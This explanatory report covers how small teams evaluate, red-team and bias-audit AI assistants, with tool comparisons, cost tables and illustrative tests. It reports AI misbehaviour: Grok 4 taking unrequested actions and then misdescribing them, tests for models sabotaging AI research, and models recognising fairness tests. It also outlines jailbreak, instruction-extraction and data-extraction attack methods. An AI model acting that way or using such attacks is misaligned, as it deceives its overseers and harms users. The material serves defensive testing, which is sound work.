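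| Inspect | Knowledge, coding, behaviour, agent tasks; over 200 ready-made tests | Python; a laptop for most tests of hosted models | Text match, judge model, own code | Yes, with isolated tools | UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs; Generality Labs maintains the test library | MIT |
| lm-evaluation-harness | Over 60 academic benchmarks | Command line; a GPU for open-weight models | Answer probabilities, text match, own code | Not its purpose | EleutherAI | MIT |
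| HELM | Broad suites of static tests, such as MedHELM | Command line and Python; a GPU for open-weight models | Text match and other metrics; judge models in some suites | Mainly static tests | Stanford University | Apache 2.0 |
| garak | Over 190 probes for jailbreaks, data leaks, false claims and other weaknesses | Command line; a laptop if the target runs elsewhere | A detector matched to each probe | Yes, as targets | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 |
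| PyRIT | Attacks over several turns, in text, audio, images and video | Python and knowledge of attacks | Judge models, Microsoft's content filter, own code | Through custom connections | Microsoft | MIT |
| Promptfoo | The team's own test cases and generated attacks | A configuration file; a laptop | Automated checks and judge models | Through custom connections | OpenAI announced its purchase in March 2026 | MIT |

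Hardware rarely determines which tool a team chooses if a provider hosts its model. The release page for Inspect's test library, *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026), recommends 100 GB of free disk space to run every test, including 65 GB for tests that use containers. Most tests need only 0.5 GB of free memory, but a few container tests need up to 32 GB.

Skills matter more. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) point out in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* that PyRIT's users have to know which attacks suit a target and how to combine the converters that disguise a prompt. They work for Dreadnode, which makes a competing product, so they have a reason to stress the difficulty, but their description fits a toolkit that Microsoft's red team built for its own work. Garak needs less expertise because each probe comes with a recommended detector. Promptfoo's users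 describe their tests in a structured text file and need almost no programming.

A language model can supply some of the skills a small team lacks. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect's full documentation as a single file of about 185,000 tokens for this purpose. Claude Sonnet 5.5 can read the whole file for 37 cents, then draft a test for the team to correct.

The lm-evaluation-harness suits teams that train or adapt open-weight models. Many of its multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities that a model gives to each answer, which most commercial providers don't reveal. Its documentation, *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, lists NVIDIA and Mosaic ML among the organisations that use the tool internally. HELM is most useful for comparing many models on a broad, shared set of tests. A company that has already chosen its model rarely needs this, unless one of HELM's specialist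 suites matches its product.

OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo and promised to keep developing the open-source project. The MIT licence also lets anyone copy the code and continue it independently. OpenAI sells some of the models that customers use Promptfoo to test. This doesn't make the results wrong, but a team that relies on Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with a rival's should read the default grading instructions. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that the free version limits the number of red-teaming probes.

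A team with a Python programmer should probably start with Inspect, because it can test both what an assistant writes and what it does. Promptfoo is easier for a team without a programmer. Garak is worth trying for an afternoon in either case.

### An illustration: testing a customer-service assistant

Two people at an online furniture shop want to test an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 5.5. It answers questions about deliveries and returns, looks up orders and can issue refunds. The figures below are illustrative, based on the earlier prices and $60 hourly staff cost.

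The team installs Inspect and connects it to a copy of the assistant that has the same instructions as the live one. They then build a fake order database and fake refund tools, because a successful attack on the live system could send real money to a stranger.

Next they write 200 questions. Eighty are about the shop's policies, such as whether a customer can return a sofa after 40 days, and 60 are attempts to extract the assistant's instructions or another customer's address. The other 60 are harmless requests that might look suspicious, such as a customer asking what personal data the shop holds on them. Without these, a change that made the assistant refuse almost everything would look like an improvement.

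They also write 30 tasks that require tools. In one, a customer with a 45-day-old order becomes angry and demands a refund. A short script checks the fake database afterwards for a refund that broke the rules, so these tasks need no judge model. GPT-6 Astra grades the answers to the 200 questions. They run each question and each task three times.

| Work | Model calls | Model bill | Staff hours |
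|---|---|---|---|
| Install Inspect and connect the assistant | A few | Under $1 | 4 |
| Build the fake database and tools | None | None | 12 |
| Write 200 questions with marking guidance | None | None | 16 |
| Write 30 tasks with checking scripts | None | None | 12 |
| Ask the questions | 600 | $4.80 | None |
| Judge the answers | 600 | $13.20 | None |
| Run the tasks | 720 | $8.28 | None |
| Read transcripts and check grades | None | None | 12 |
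| Total | About 1,920 | About $26 | 56 |

The bill is based on 2,000 input and 400 output tokens per question, and 1,200 input and 200 output tokens per judgement. Each task takes eight calls, starting with 3,000 tokens and adding 500 per call, including 200 written by the model. Mistakes and trial runs might double the bill to about $50. The 56 hours cost $3,360, and only 16 of them are spent setting up software. A rerun after a change of instructions costs another $26 and takes perhaps half a day of reading.

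If no task produced an improper refund, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 10%, counting the 30 tasks as 30 trials. Counting all 90 rollouts as independent would lower the bound to about 3%, but three attempts at the same task are not independent. The shop could reasonably conclude that the assistant doesn't routinely break the refund rules, but it would need far more tasks to rule out one failure in every hundred conversations.

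The pair could also run garak on the test copy. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the documentation for version 0.18.0, includes a sample result with 840 responses to one probe, or 168 prompts at the default of five responses each. At the shop's price of 0.8 cents per answer, those responses would cost $6.72. Garak runs every active probe unless the user selects some, so the pair should start with those for prompt injection (hidden or disguised instructions), leaked instructions and leaked data. They can skip the probes for writing malicious software, which matter less for a furniture shop.

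### How the tool can change the result

A score depends partly on the software that produced it. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for attacking open-weight models, provides the clearest measurement of this effect. One of its attacks searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply with a harmful request when added to it. Some of these strings are impossible to type, because neighbouring fragments merge when software converts the text into tokens. Earlier tools looked for such merges inside the added string but missed those at its edges. Fixing this and related faults raised the attack's measured success by up to 28% with the same model, data and attack method, which means the older software had made the model look safer than it was.

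That fault affects only attacks that work directly on tokens, so the furniture shop can ignore it. Batching, which means processing several prompts together to save time, is a concern for anyone who runs an open-weight model because it can change the model's answers. *AdversariaLLM* compared batched answers from Llama 3.1 8B with the answers it gave one prompt at a time. Random variation was switched off, so the two sets should have been almost identical. With the usual code, only 19% matched over 256 tokens. The toolbox's own code raised this to 71%.

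Benchmarks can also contain errors. *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026) lists the corrections in version 0.4.12, from May 2026. Earlier code had removed bracketed expressions from the answers to GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and dropped the body of the question in RACE, a reading exam. In MMLU-Pro, it had shown the model worked example answers as if the user had written them. Scores from before and after these fixes may not be comparable, even on the same benchmark.

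Some differences are matters of choice. The preview of the harness's next major version lets a user run the same questions in different formats. In one, the prompt lists lettered options and the model picks a letter. In another, called cloze, the prompt leaves out the options, and the harness compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question. Both formats are valid, but they measure slightly different abilities, and the choice can matter a lot. In Hangya and colleagues' tests of small models, described earlier, one low-compute way of scoring probabilities nearly reversed the ranking on factual questions.

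Default graders need the most care in safety work. In Inspect, the model under test grades its own answers unless the tester names another judge, which takes one extra setting. Having the target answer to compare with helps, but the model may miss the same subtle errors that it made. Exact matching can also go wrong. Until October 2026, two of Inspect's text-matching scorers gave a perfect score whenever cleaning up the target answer left it empty.

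Some of garak's detectors search for keywords, which has the faults described in the previous section, and others are small trained classifiers. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, warn that such classifiers struggle with kinds of harm absent from their training data. A "fail" in garak's report is therefore a reason to read the response, and the reported failure rate is an estimate that the team has to check by reading responses itself.

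### What free software leaves the team to pay for

A library of 200 tests may contain none about a shop's returns policy. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, examined which ideas ten common benchmarks cover. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break a model's activations into many separate features that people can try to interpret. The least-covered ideas included an assistant's own instructions and its professional boundaries when a user asks it to play a role. Another 314 ideas, about 1% of the total, were missing altogether.

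This gap is unsurprising because the ten benchmarks mainly test facts, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. A business adds instructions and boundaries when it turns a general model into an assistant, and it will usually have to write the tests for those itself. In the illustration, writing them took 28 of the 56 hours, and checking the results took another 12.

Maintenance takes fewer resources, but it is ongoing. Inspect had 11 releases between 6 and 31 October 2026, and four of them listed changes that could break existing tests. One of the other seven changed the order in which some tests send text and images to the model, and the UK AI Security Institute warned that those tests' baseline scores might shift.

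A team can avoid surprises by staying on one version, but then it misses security fixes. Before a release in mid-October, when Inspect read a file from a Docker container, the tester's own machine could unpack an archive that the agent controlled. This is a serious risk with an agent that might try to break out of its container, but it hardly matters for a shop assistant with three fake tools. The sensible routine is to keep the same version throughout a study, upgrade between studies and rerun a small set of old tests after each upgrade.

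Maintaining other people's tests is even harder. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), which describes running Inspect's shared library, concludes that evaluations need more statistical rigour and community coordination than ordinary software does. In a funding request, Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals* team described the alternative to a shared library as unmaintained research code scattered across individual projects.

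Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that the shared library had reached more than 120 evaluations, and its maintainers could no longer guarantee quality and compatibility in a single package. Since May 2026, they have accepted only listings that point to code hosted elsewhere. A new test can fail most of the quality checks and still be listed, though users can see the results. A small team should read 20 of a listed test's questions and their grades before trusting its score.

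### Reusing published results

A small team can save money by using evaluation results that others have already published. These results are often hard to reuse because they consist of a single score, without the instructions, scaffold or individual answers behind it. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, addresses this with a shared format for results and software that checks files and converts logs from HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect. Hugging Face hosts the collection, which has results from dozens of contributors.

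Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result twice would save more money than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks combined. This seems overstated, because using a result twice halves the cost, and keeping only the medium-difficulty tasks in an agent benchmark already saves about as much or more. The better argument for reuse is that it keeps every task, including those that reveal rare failures a smaller test would miss. A team that shares its own logs should first remove customers' data and hold back some questions, since published questions can end up in the training data of later models.

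Public trackers publish results from the same tests for many models, so a team can compare models without running the tests itself. Suppose a tracker shows agents built on three different models cheating on their tasks in 1%, 4% and 60% of runs. The gap between 1% and 60% would be large enough for a team choosing an agent's model to take seriously, even if its own tasks are different, but the gap between 1% and 4% could easily shrink or reverse with another scaffold. None of the three figures would be an estimate of how often the furniture shop's assistant issues improper refunds.

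Another group's results carry over best to a product when they show that the underlying model has an ability. If the group shows that a model can find exploitable flaws in software, every product built on that version of the model contains that ability, even if the product's instructions and tools keep users from reaching it. A finding that a model lacks an ability is weaker, because a better scaffold may reveal it.

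Findings about behaviour depend much more on the set-up. *AdversariaLLM* gives the example of a model trained to resist attacks under one set of opening instructions. It may look robust and overcautious under those instructions, but less so under different ones. A rate of harmful answers applies to another deployment only if the model version, instructions, tools and users are similar, and both teams define harm the same way. Few businesses can match all of these conditions. TAU-bench, for instance, has a set of customer-service tasks at an imaginary airline, and Hugging Face puts the cost of testing one agent on it at between $0.31 and $180. The furniture shop could use it to learn how reliably a model follows a written policy while using tools, but not whether the model follows the shop's own policy.

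Published failures are easier to use than published successes. If someone reports that a particular prompt makes a model reveal its instructions, the shop can try that prompt 50 times on its own assistant for about 40 cents. The shop still has to run its own test if the report says the same model resisted every attack.

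## Can a small team red-team a system well?

A benchmark measures failures that someone has already thought of. Red teamers look for other failures by testing the whole product as a hostile or careless user might use it. A small team can find most of the failures that ordinary users and casual attackers will run into, but it can't rule out that a skilled attacker with weeks to spare would succeed.

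### From harm to retest

Microsoft has published one of the fullest accounts of how a large red team works. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations that the company's team had completed by October 2024. It advises starting with the damage a failure could do where people will use the product, then working backwards to how someone could cause it. The same model poses far more risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps with creative writing.

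Take the housing charity with a chatbot for tenants. Its staff might worry that the chatbot will tell a tenant to leave a home they have a right to stay in, reveal another tenant's details, or give a routine answer to someone who has mentioned violence at home. The team can treat each of these harms in the same way:

1. Write down what counts as a failure before anyone sees an answer.
2. Decide whose behaviour to imitate. Microsoft's team plays ordinary users as well as attackers, because both can trigger a failure. A confused tenant may matter more to the charity than a hacker.
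3. Probe a test copy of the system and keep every transcript.
4. Grade the transcripts against the written definition, and let a caseworker settle the doubtful ones.
5. Fix the cause, which may lie in the chatbot's instructions, its tools or the documents it reads.
6. Retest with the original attack, several rewordings of it, and harmless requests that resemble it.

Teams are most tempted to skimp on the last step, retesting after a fix. A fix can block one wording and leave others working, or make the chatbot refuse reasonable questions. Dheekonda and colleagues cite Microsoft's Phi-3 models, which remained vulnerable to new techniques after several rounds of attack and repair. At Microsoft, the red team finds problems and the product teams fix them. In a charity, the same two people may do both jobs, so it helps if someone else does the retest.

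A team can skip attacks that rely on abilities its model lacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model may be unable to read an encoded instruction that a larger model would decode and obey, so trying such attacks on it wastes effort. A charity that rents a leading commercial model can't skip these attacks.

### Simple attacks first

Purpura and colleagues sort attacks into four classes. Prompt-based attacks use ordinary language, such as role-play or disguised instructions. Token-based attacks alter a request's characters, encoding or language. Gradient-based attacks use the model's parameters to calculate text that makes the model comply. Infrastructure attacks tamper with the documents, tools or data the system relies on.

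A small team can try the first two classes on any product and test part of the fourth by altering documents in its own copy. Gradient-based attacks need the model's parameters and far more computing power. Microsoft's experience suggests that a team testing a finished product loses little by skipping them. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. For example, one model that accepted images usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when similar requests appeared inside an image.

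The connections between a model and the rest of a product can matter more than the model itself. In another operation, the team used hand-written prompts to find the names of a product's internal functions, got the product to write a script that called them, and ran the script to extract users' private data. A test of the model alone would have missed this, because the private data and the functions belonged to the surrounding software.

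Microsoft's own team chose which cases to describe, so these cases don't show how often simple attacks are enough. They do support spending the first day on simple attacks against the complete product.

### People, scripts and both together

The largest comparison of manual and automated attacks uses data from Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking language models. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal protected information. It grouped each user's attempts at a challenge together and measured whether the user eventually solved it.

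| How the user worked | User–challenge pairs | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | About 6,300 | 47.6% |
| With any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| Automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Automation and manual work | 187 | 63.1% |

Automation probably helps, but by less than the full 22-point gap. People who can write an attack script are likely to be more skilled and more determined than those who can't. Mulla and colleagues also sorted sessions in a way that favours automation. They labelled any session of ten or fewer messages as manual, so a visitor who typed three messages and left counts as a manual failure. The lower success rate for mixed work doesn't show that combining manual and automated attacks is worse, since some users may have turned to scripts only after failing a challenge by hand.

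Working by hand was faster on some challenges that called for creative reasoning, where successful users often finished about five times sooner. Purpura and colleagues cite research in which human panels were much better than the automated methods of the time at attacks that build up over a conversation, though automated methods for such attacks have appeared since. Mulla and colleagues recommend having people devise the strategy and using scripts to explore its variations. At the charity, a caseworker might discover that the chatbot gives bad advice when a tenant misremembers the date on a notice, and a script could then try 200 dates and phrasings.

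Mulla and colleagues work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and sells tools for automated red teaming. Dheekonda and colleagues, from the same company, go further and claim that an AI agent can cut red teaming from weeks to hours. The operator describes a goal in plain language, and the agent picks from more than 45 attacks and 450 ways of altering a prompt, runs them, grades the responses and drafts a report. The agent had a success rate of about 85% on Meta's Llama Scout model without any human-written code.

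The 85% is evidence of how easily Llama Scout could be attacked, not of how much time was saved. Most of the time saved would have gone on building attack software, so the saving depends on how much of that work a team would otherwise have done. In the furniture shop's test, reading and checking took 12 of the 56 hours, and those would remain even if an agent did all the set-up and writing perfectly. The saving would still be large, but Dreadnode has an obvious interest in the claim, and a team should time its own first project before relying on it.

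### Automated auditing with Petri and Bloom

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for automated audits, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short scenario describing what one model, the auditor, should explore. The auditor plays the user and invents the results of any tools the model under test tries to use. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then reads the whole transcript and scores it for traits such as deception, flattery and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic says testing a new idea this way takes only minutes of hands-on work.

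Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, measures one chosen behaviour in depth. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages, in which a model studies the user's description of the behaviour, writes scenarios that might provoke it, acts them out with the model under test, and grades the results. A team could use Petri to discover that its assistant sometimes invents policies, then use Bloom to estimate how often this happens across 100 situations. Anthropic has since combined the two tools and handed Petri's development to the non-profit Meridian Labs, so that no AI company controls it.

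These tools have found differences between models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports a test of 181 scenarios, each run with two different auditors. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misdescribing them when questioned. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both now superseded, did best overall and rarely deceived users or helped with misuse. The UK AI Security Institute uses Petri as a major part of its tests of whether models will sabotage AI research.

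To check Bloom's accuracy, Gupta and colleagues wrote instructions that gave Claude models ten odd habits, such as flattery or growing steadily more cheerful. They hid these instructions from the auditor and the judge. Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model displayed about as often as the altered one, according to the transcripts. This is a good result, but a habit that a model is instructed to display is probably easier to detect than an occasional fault in a real product.

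Gupta and colleagues also scored 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best judge, with a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. However, a judge that scored every transcript two points too high would still rank them perfectly, while pushing many borderline cases over Bloom's usual threshold of seven out of ten. A team that wants to report a rate of harm therefore still has to label some of its own transcripts and correct for the judge's errors, as it would for a static test.

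A poor auditor can miss a model's bad behavior. In tests for the habit of growing more cheerful, GPT-5 as auditor found a gap of only about one point between the altered and ordinary models, while other auditors found about six. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, the current manual for Petri, names a weak auditor as the most common cause of disappointing results. It advises users to look first at the scores for failed or repetitive audits and to discard or rerun those cases. It also recommends comparing scores between runs instead of trusting their absolute values, which suits a team checking whether a change in instructions made its assistant worse.

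The manual lists what drives the cost of an audit but gives no prices, so a team has to estimate them. Suppose an audit lasts for Petri's default maximum of 30 turns, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as both the auditor and the model under test. The auditor starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and the other model with 1,000. Each turn adds 1,000 tokens to both histories, of which the auditor writes 400. Claude Opus 5.5 judges the result, reading 35,000 tokens and writing 2,000. Without caching, the bill is:

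| Part of one audit | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 585,000 | 12,000 | $1.29 |
| Model under test | 465,000 | 18,000 | $1.11 |
| Judge | 35,000 | 2,000 | $0.18 |
| Total | 1,085,000 | 32,000 | $2.58 |

Fifty audits would cost about $129, and reading the transcripts at ten minutes each would add $500 of staff time. Running all 181 scenarios would cost about $467. Anthropic's fuller design, with two auditors and three judges, would cost about $1,060 per model at the same prices. Halving the turns cuts the cost of an audit by two thirds, to $0.87, because the models reprocess less of the conversation. But it also removes the later turns, where slow-building failures appear.

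Most of Petri's built-in scenarios concern a model's general conduct, so the charity would have to write its own. Petri's add-on Dish lets a team run the audit with a product's real instructions and scaffold, which makes the results more relevant to that product. Bloom simulates the tools' responses, so it can't show what happens when a real payment goes through. Gupta and colleagues also advise against using Bloom to check objective facts, such as whether code works, because the judge model may lack the necessary information. For the charity, those facts include whether a statement about eviction law is correct.

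### Small attacker models

A team can also generate attacks with a small open-weight model on its own hardware. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, by rewarding it when its attacks succeeded. The attack goals came from NVIDIA's garak. The trained model attacked better than the original, including on goals held back from training.

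Training the attacker would strain a small team's resources. It used more than 36,000 prompts, and a 235-billion-parameter model to write examples and marking guidance. Using a trained attacker takes far fewer resources than training one. Padmakumar and colleagues tested their attacker only against models of 8 and 12 billion parameters, so its success is weak evidence about attacks on a leading commercial model.

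An attacker model may not need special training. In *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters rewrote each harmful request after reading the previous refusal. A run of 200 requests, with up to ten tries at each, took between half an hour and an hour on a single graphics processor. The attacker got harmful answers to 97% of the requests when the target was a second copy of the same model.

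A simpler method did about as well. Ehghaghi and colleagues also put each request into randomly chosen, ready-made templates, without using an attacker model. The templates succeeded at least as often as the attacker model on six of the nine models tested with both methods. A small team should therefore run a set of known templates first, and add an attacker model when the templates no longer reveal any failures.

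### Why the number of tries matters

Red teamers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get through within a fixed number of tries. Suppose one model complies with every harmful request on the first try and another on the tenth. With a limit of ten tries, both have a rate of 100%, even though the second takes ten times as many tries. With a limit of five, the second model has a rate of 0% and looks safe.

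A small chance of success adds up over repeated attempts, as it does over repeated runs of an agent. In the Crucible data, only 1.97% of single messages succeeded, yet users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they attempted. Both figures are accurate, so attacks can look unlikely or likely to succeed depending on whether success is measured per message or per challenge.

Tries also differ in how much computation they need. One template takes a single call to the model, while one step of a gradient-based attack may test more than 100 candidate texts. Ehghaghi and colleagues measure an attack by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. They estimate that a model uses 2*NL* operations to process text, where *N* is the number of parameters and *L* is the number of tokens. They add up the operations used by the model under attack, any attacker model and the judge, then find the average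 number per request at which half of the requests have succeeded.

They applied this to ten open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives their results for four of these models on HarmBench, a set of 200 harmful requests, with a limit of ten tries.

| Model | Success, gradient attack | Success, templates | Operations to reach 50%, gradient attack | Operations to reach 50%, templates |
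|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 99% | 20 trillion | 8 trillion |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 73% | 94% | 400 trillion | 23 trillion |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 86% | Not reached | 21 trillion |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 83% | 189 trillion | 25 trillion |

Breaking the larger Qwen2.5 model with the gradient attack took 20 times as much computation as breaking the small one. Most of that increase follows from the model's size, since it is about 15 times larger and takes about 15 times as many operations to run, though Ehghaghi and colleagues treat the increase as greater resistance. The attack's success rate is better evidence that the larger model resisted more, at 73% compared with 99% for the small model. Against templates, the larger model was nearly as weak as the small one.

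The last two rows compare a model with a version that had extra safety training. The training helped a little against templates but made the model easier to break with the gradient attack. A team that tried only one of these attacks could misjudge whether the training had worked.

Differences between kinds of harm are easier to interpret, because the model stays the same. For Qwen3-4B-SafeRL under template attacks, the computation needed to reach 50% varied about fivefold between harassment and cybercrime, the two extremes. The extra training had substantially increased the computation needed to elicit harassment but reduced it for cybercrime and other illegal activities. This is one small model under one type of attack, so the factor of five may not hold elsewhere. The variation is still a good reason to report each harm separately, because an average would hide the one the model resists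 least.

Computation is a poor measure of what an attacker spends to attack a product on a website. The furniture shop pays for every message to its assistant, including hostile ones, while the attacker spends time and risks losing an account. The shop can adapt the idea by recording how many messages and minutes each successful attack took, and whether it needed special skill. A failure that a bored customer can cause in two minutes deserves attention before one that took an expert a day, unless the second would do far more damage.

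### Local knowledge, volunteers and expert attackers

A small team often knows things about its users that a large laboratory doesn't. The charity's caseworkers know which letters frighten tenants, what people leave out when they are embarrassed, and which mistakes about a deadline could make someone lose their home. No study here measures how much this knowledge improves red teaming, but a team needs it for the first step of Microsoft's method, deciding which harms matter.

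Language skills can be another advantage. Purpura and colleagues cite research in which attacks succeeded against GPT-4 in languages with little online text, which its safety training had not covered. Microsoft's team used such languages in the operation that extracted private data. A caseworker who speaks Somali or Bengali can test whether the chatbot's safeguards work and its advice is sound in that language. The same person should grade the answers, because a judge model may have the same weakness. Translating a set of English attacks is a useful start, but it won't reproduce how tenants mix languages or describe their problems.

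Volunteers can add languages and points of view, but most will contribute little if the organiser only invites them to break the system. On Crucible, 41% of users never solved a challenge. The median user sent 18 messages, while the most active sent 37,698, more than a sixth of all messages. Purpura and colleagues report that attacks collected from crowds can repeat a few formulas and cover few new weaknesses.

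A small, planned session should therefore work better than an open invitation. The charity could give ten volunteers different roles, languages and harms to explore, and ask each for six conversations of ten turns. If each conversation starts with 2,000 tokens and each turn adds 500, 400 of them written by the chatbot, all 60 would cost about $7.50 on Sonnet 5.5. Planning, supervision and grading would cost far more. Volunteers should use invented personal details, and those who test for responses about violence or self-harm need the option to stop.

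Specialist risks are much harder for a small team to assess. A caseworker can see that a chatbot has given detailed instructions for making a pathogen or breaking into a network, but can't tell whether the instructions would work. A judge model isn't reliable for this either, since its assessment may also be wrong. The team can test whether its product refuses such requests, but it needs outside experts to judge how dangerous an answer is.

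Small teams also fall short on persistence. Users sent 55,201 messages to Crucible's hardest challenge, and only 0.03% succeeded. If every message had that chance of success, a team that sent 500 would have about a 14% chance of seeing at least one. Skilled attackers also study a defence and design attacks to get around it. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite research in which such attackers got past 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time, although those defences had almost never failed in their original tests.

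A small team can't match that effort, so it should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage they can do. The furniture shop can cap refunds in its payment software, where no message to the assistant can change the limit. The charity can block the chatbot's access to other tenants' records.

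## What does a useful bias audit require?

A red teamer can often recognise a failure from one transcript, but discrimination seldom shows up that way, so a bias audit has to compare groups. If the housing charity's chatbot gives Mohammed a curt answer about his deposit, nobody can tell from that answer alone whether Martin would have received a better one.

An auditor can do this with real records or with paired inputs. Suppose the furniture shop leases software that screens job applicants, and its records show that the software passed 50% of men and 40% of women. These records show real outcomes but don't explain the gap, since the men may have had more experience. The shop could instead send the software two copies of the same application, one under the name James and one under the name Jane. If James does better across many such pairs, the name is the cause. This test can miss the effects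 of other differences between real men's and women's applications, such as career breaks.

To compare records, the auditor must know every applicant's group and result, and have enough applicants in each group. Testing with paired inputs requires no personal data, but the auditor must be able to send made-up applications to the system.

### Impact ratios and small groups

The usual measure for real records is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so the women's ratio only just passes. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal definition of discrimination.

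The ratio takes no account of sample size. If men and women had equal prospects, a gap as large as the one in this example would still arise by chance about 16% of the time. The number of people needed in each group to detect a difference between selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. By this formula, detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 40% takes about 385 people per group.

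Suppose one ethnic group has only 30 applicants, while the comparison group has several thousand and a selection rate of 50%. If the small group's true rate is 40%, the audit has about a 20% chance of detecting the difference. That chance reaches 80% only if the true rate is as low as 27%. The four-fifths rule is no more reliable. If 12 of the 30 are selected, the ratio is 0.80, and if 11 are, it is 0.73, so a single selection can decide whether the group passes. Even if the software treats both groups identically, the ratio has a 10% chance of falling below 0.8.

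An audit needs more people when selection is rare. Telling a selection rate of 2% from one of 1.5%, an impact ratio of 0.75, takes about 10,800 people per group. With very large samples, the four-fifths rule can miss a real difference. If software passes 50% of one group and 45% of another, with 10,000 people in each, the ratio of 0.9 satisfies the rule even though the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

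A small employer can combine several years of records if neither the software nor the way the employer uses its scores has changed. Otherwise, it should publish the counts and acknowledge that they can't show whether the software is biased. Paired inputs are more promising because the employer can create as many as it needs.

### Testing with paired inputs

Economists developed the paired design to study human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) traces it to a 2004 experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Callbacks were rare, so the gap was only 3.2 percentage points, but the impact ratio was about 0.67.

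Gao and colleagues repeated the design with 14 language models. They took 6,006 real job postings and made four pairs of candidates for each, identical except for a name associated with Black or White Americans. Each model had to answer yes or no to every candidate. A pair that gets the same answer twice contributes nothing to the gap, so the analysis depends on the pairs that get different answers. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, the White candidate alone succeeded in 953 pairs and the Black candidate alone in 443. The difference of 510, divided by 24,024 pairs, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. McNemar's test, the standard check for paired data, is

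χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

where *b* and *c* are the two counts. Here it comes to about 186, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, though the comparison includes only one older model. Their results are stronger evidence that a team can't assume the direction of bias in advance or rely on an audit of last year's model.

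In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found much less bias. They sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. For each field, they combined 12 applications with 40 names, then asked for a score, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. In hiring, applications with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale than those with White names, and shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points, with 56% shortlisted overall. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to that of any demographic group.

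Both studies tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. Gao and colleagues measured a 1.04-point gap in favour of Black names for that model, while Vohra and Ravikiran found no shortlisting gap across their five models combined. Differences in the test materials could explain the differing results. A name can change a yes-or-no decision only when the application is borderline, and 12 applications may include few borderline cases.

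When Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model four copies of one application under names associated with four races, it always ranked them equal. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models usually described a fairness test. The models also tied copies that differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that they were hiding a racial preference. But the ties do make this format useless for measuring such a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran got usable rankings by mixing stronger and weaker applications and rotating the names, so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and each place in the list.

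They also made a mistake in a side test of different wordings, where the applications given Black names were weaker, averaging 2.96 out of 5 against 3.39 for those given White names. This created an apparent penalty for Black names that disappeared when they compared comparable applications. An audit can avoid this problem by pairing every name with every application, or at least by checking that each group's applications are equally strong. They also added artificial disparities to some rankings to test whether their analysis would detect them. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't distinguish one of 0.10 from zero.

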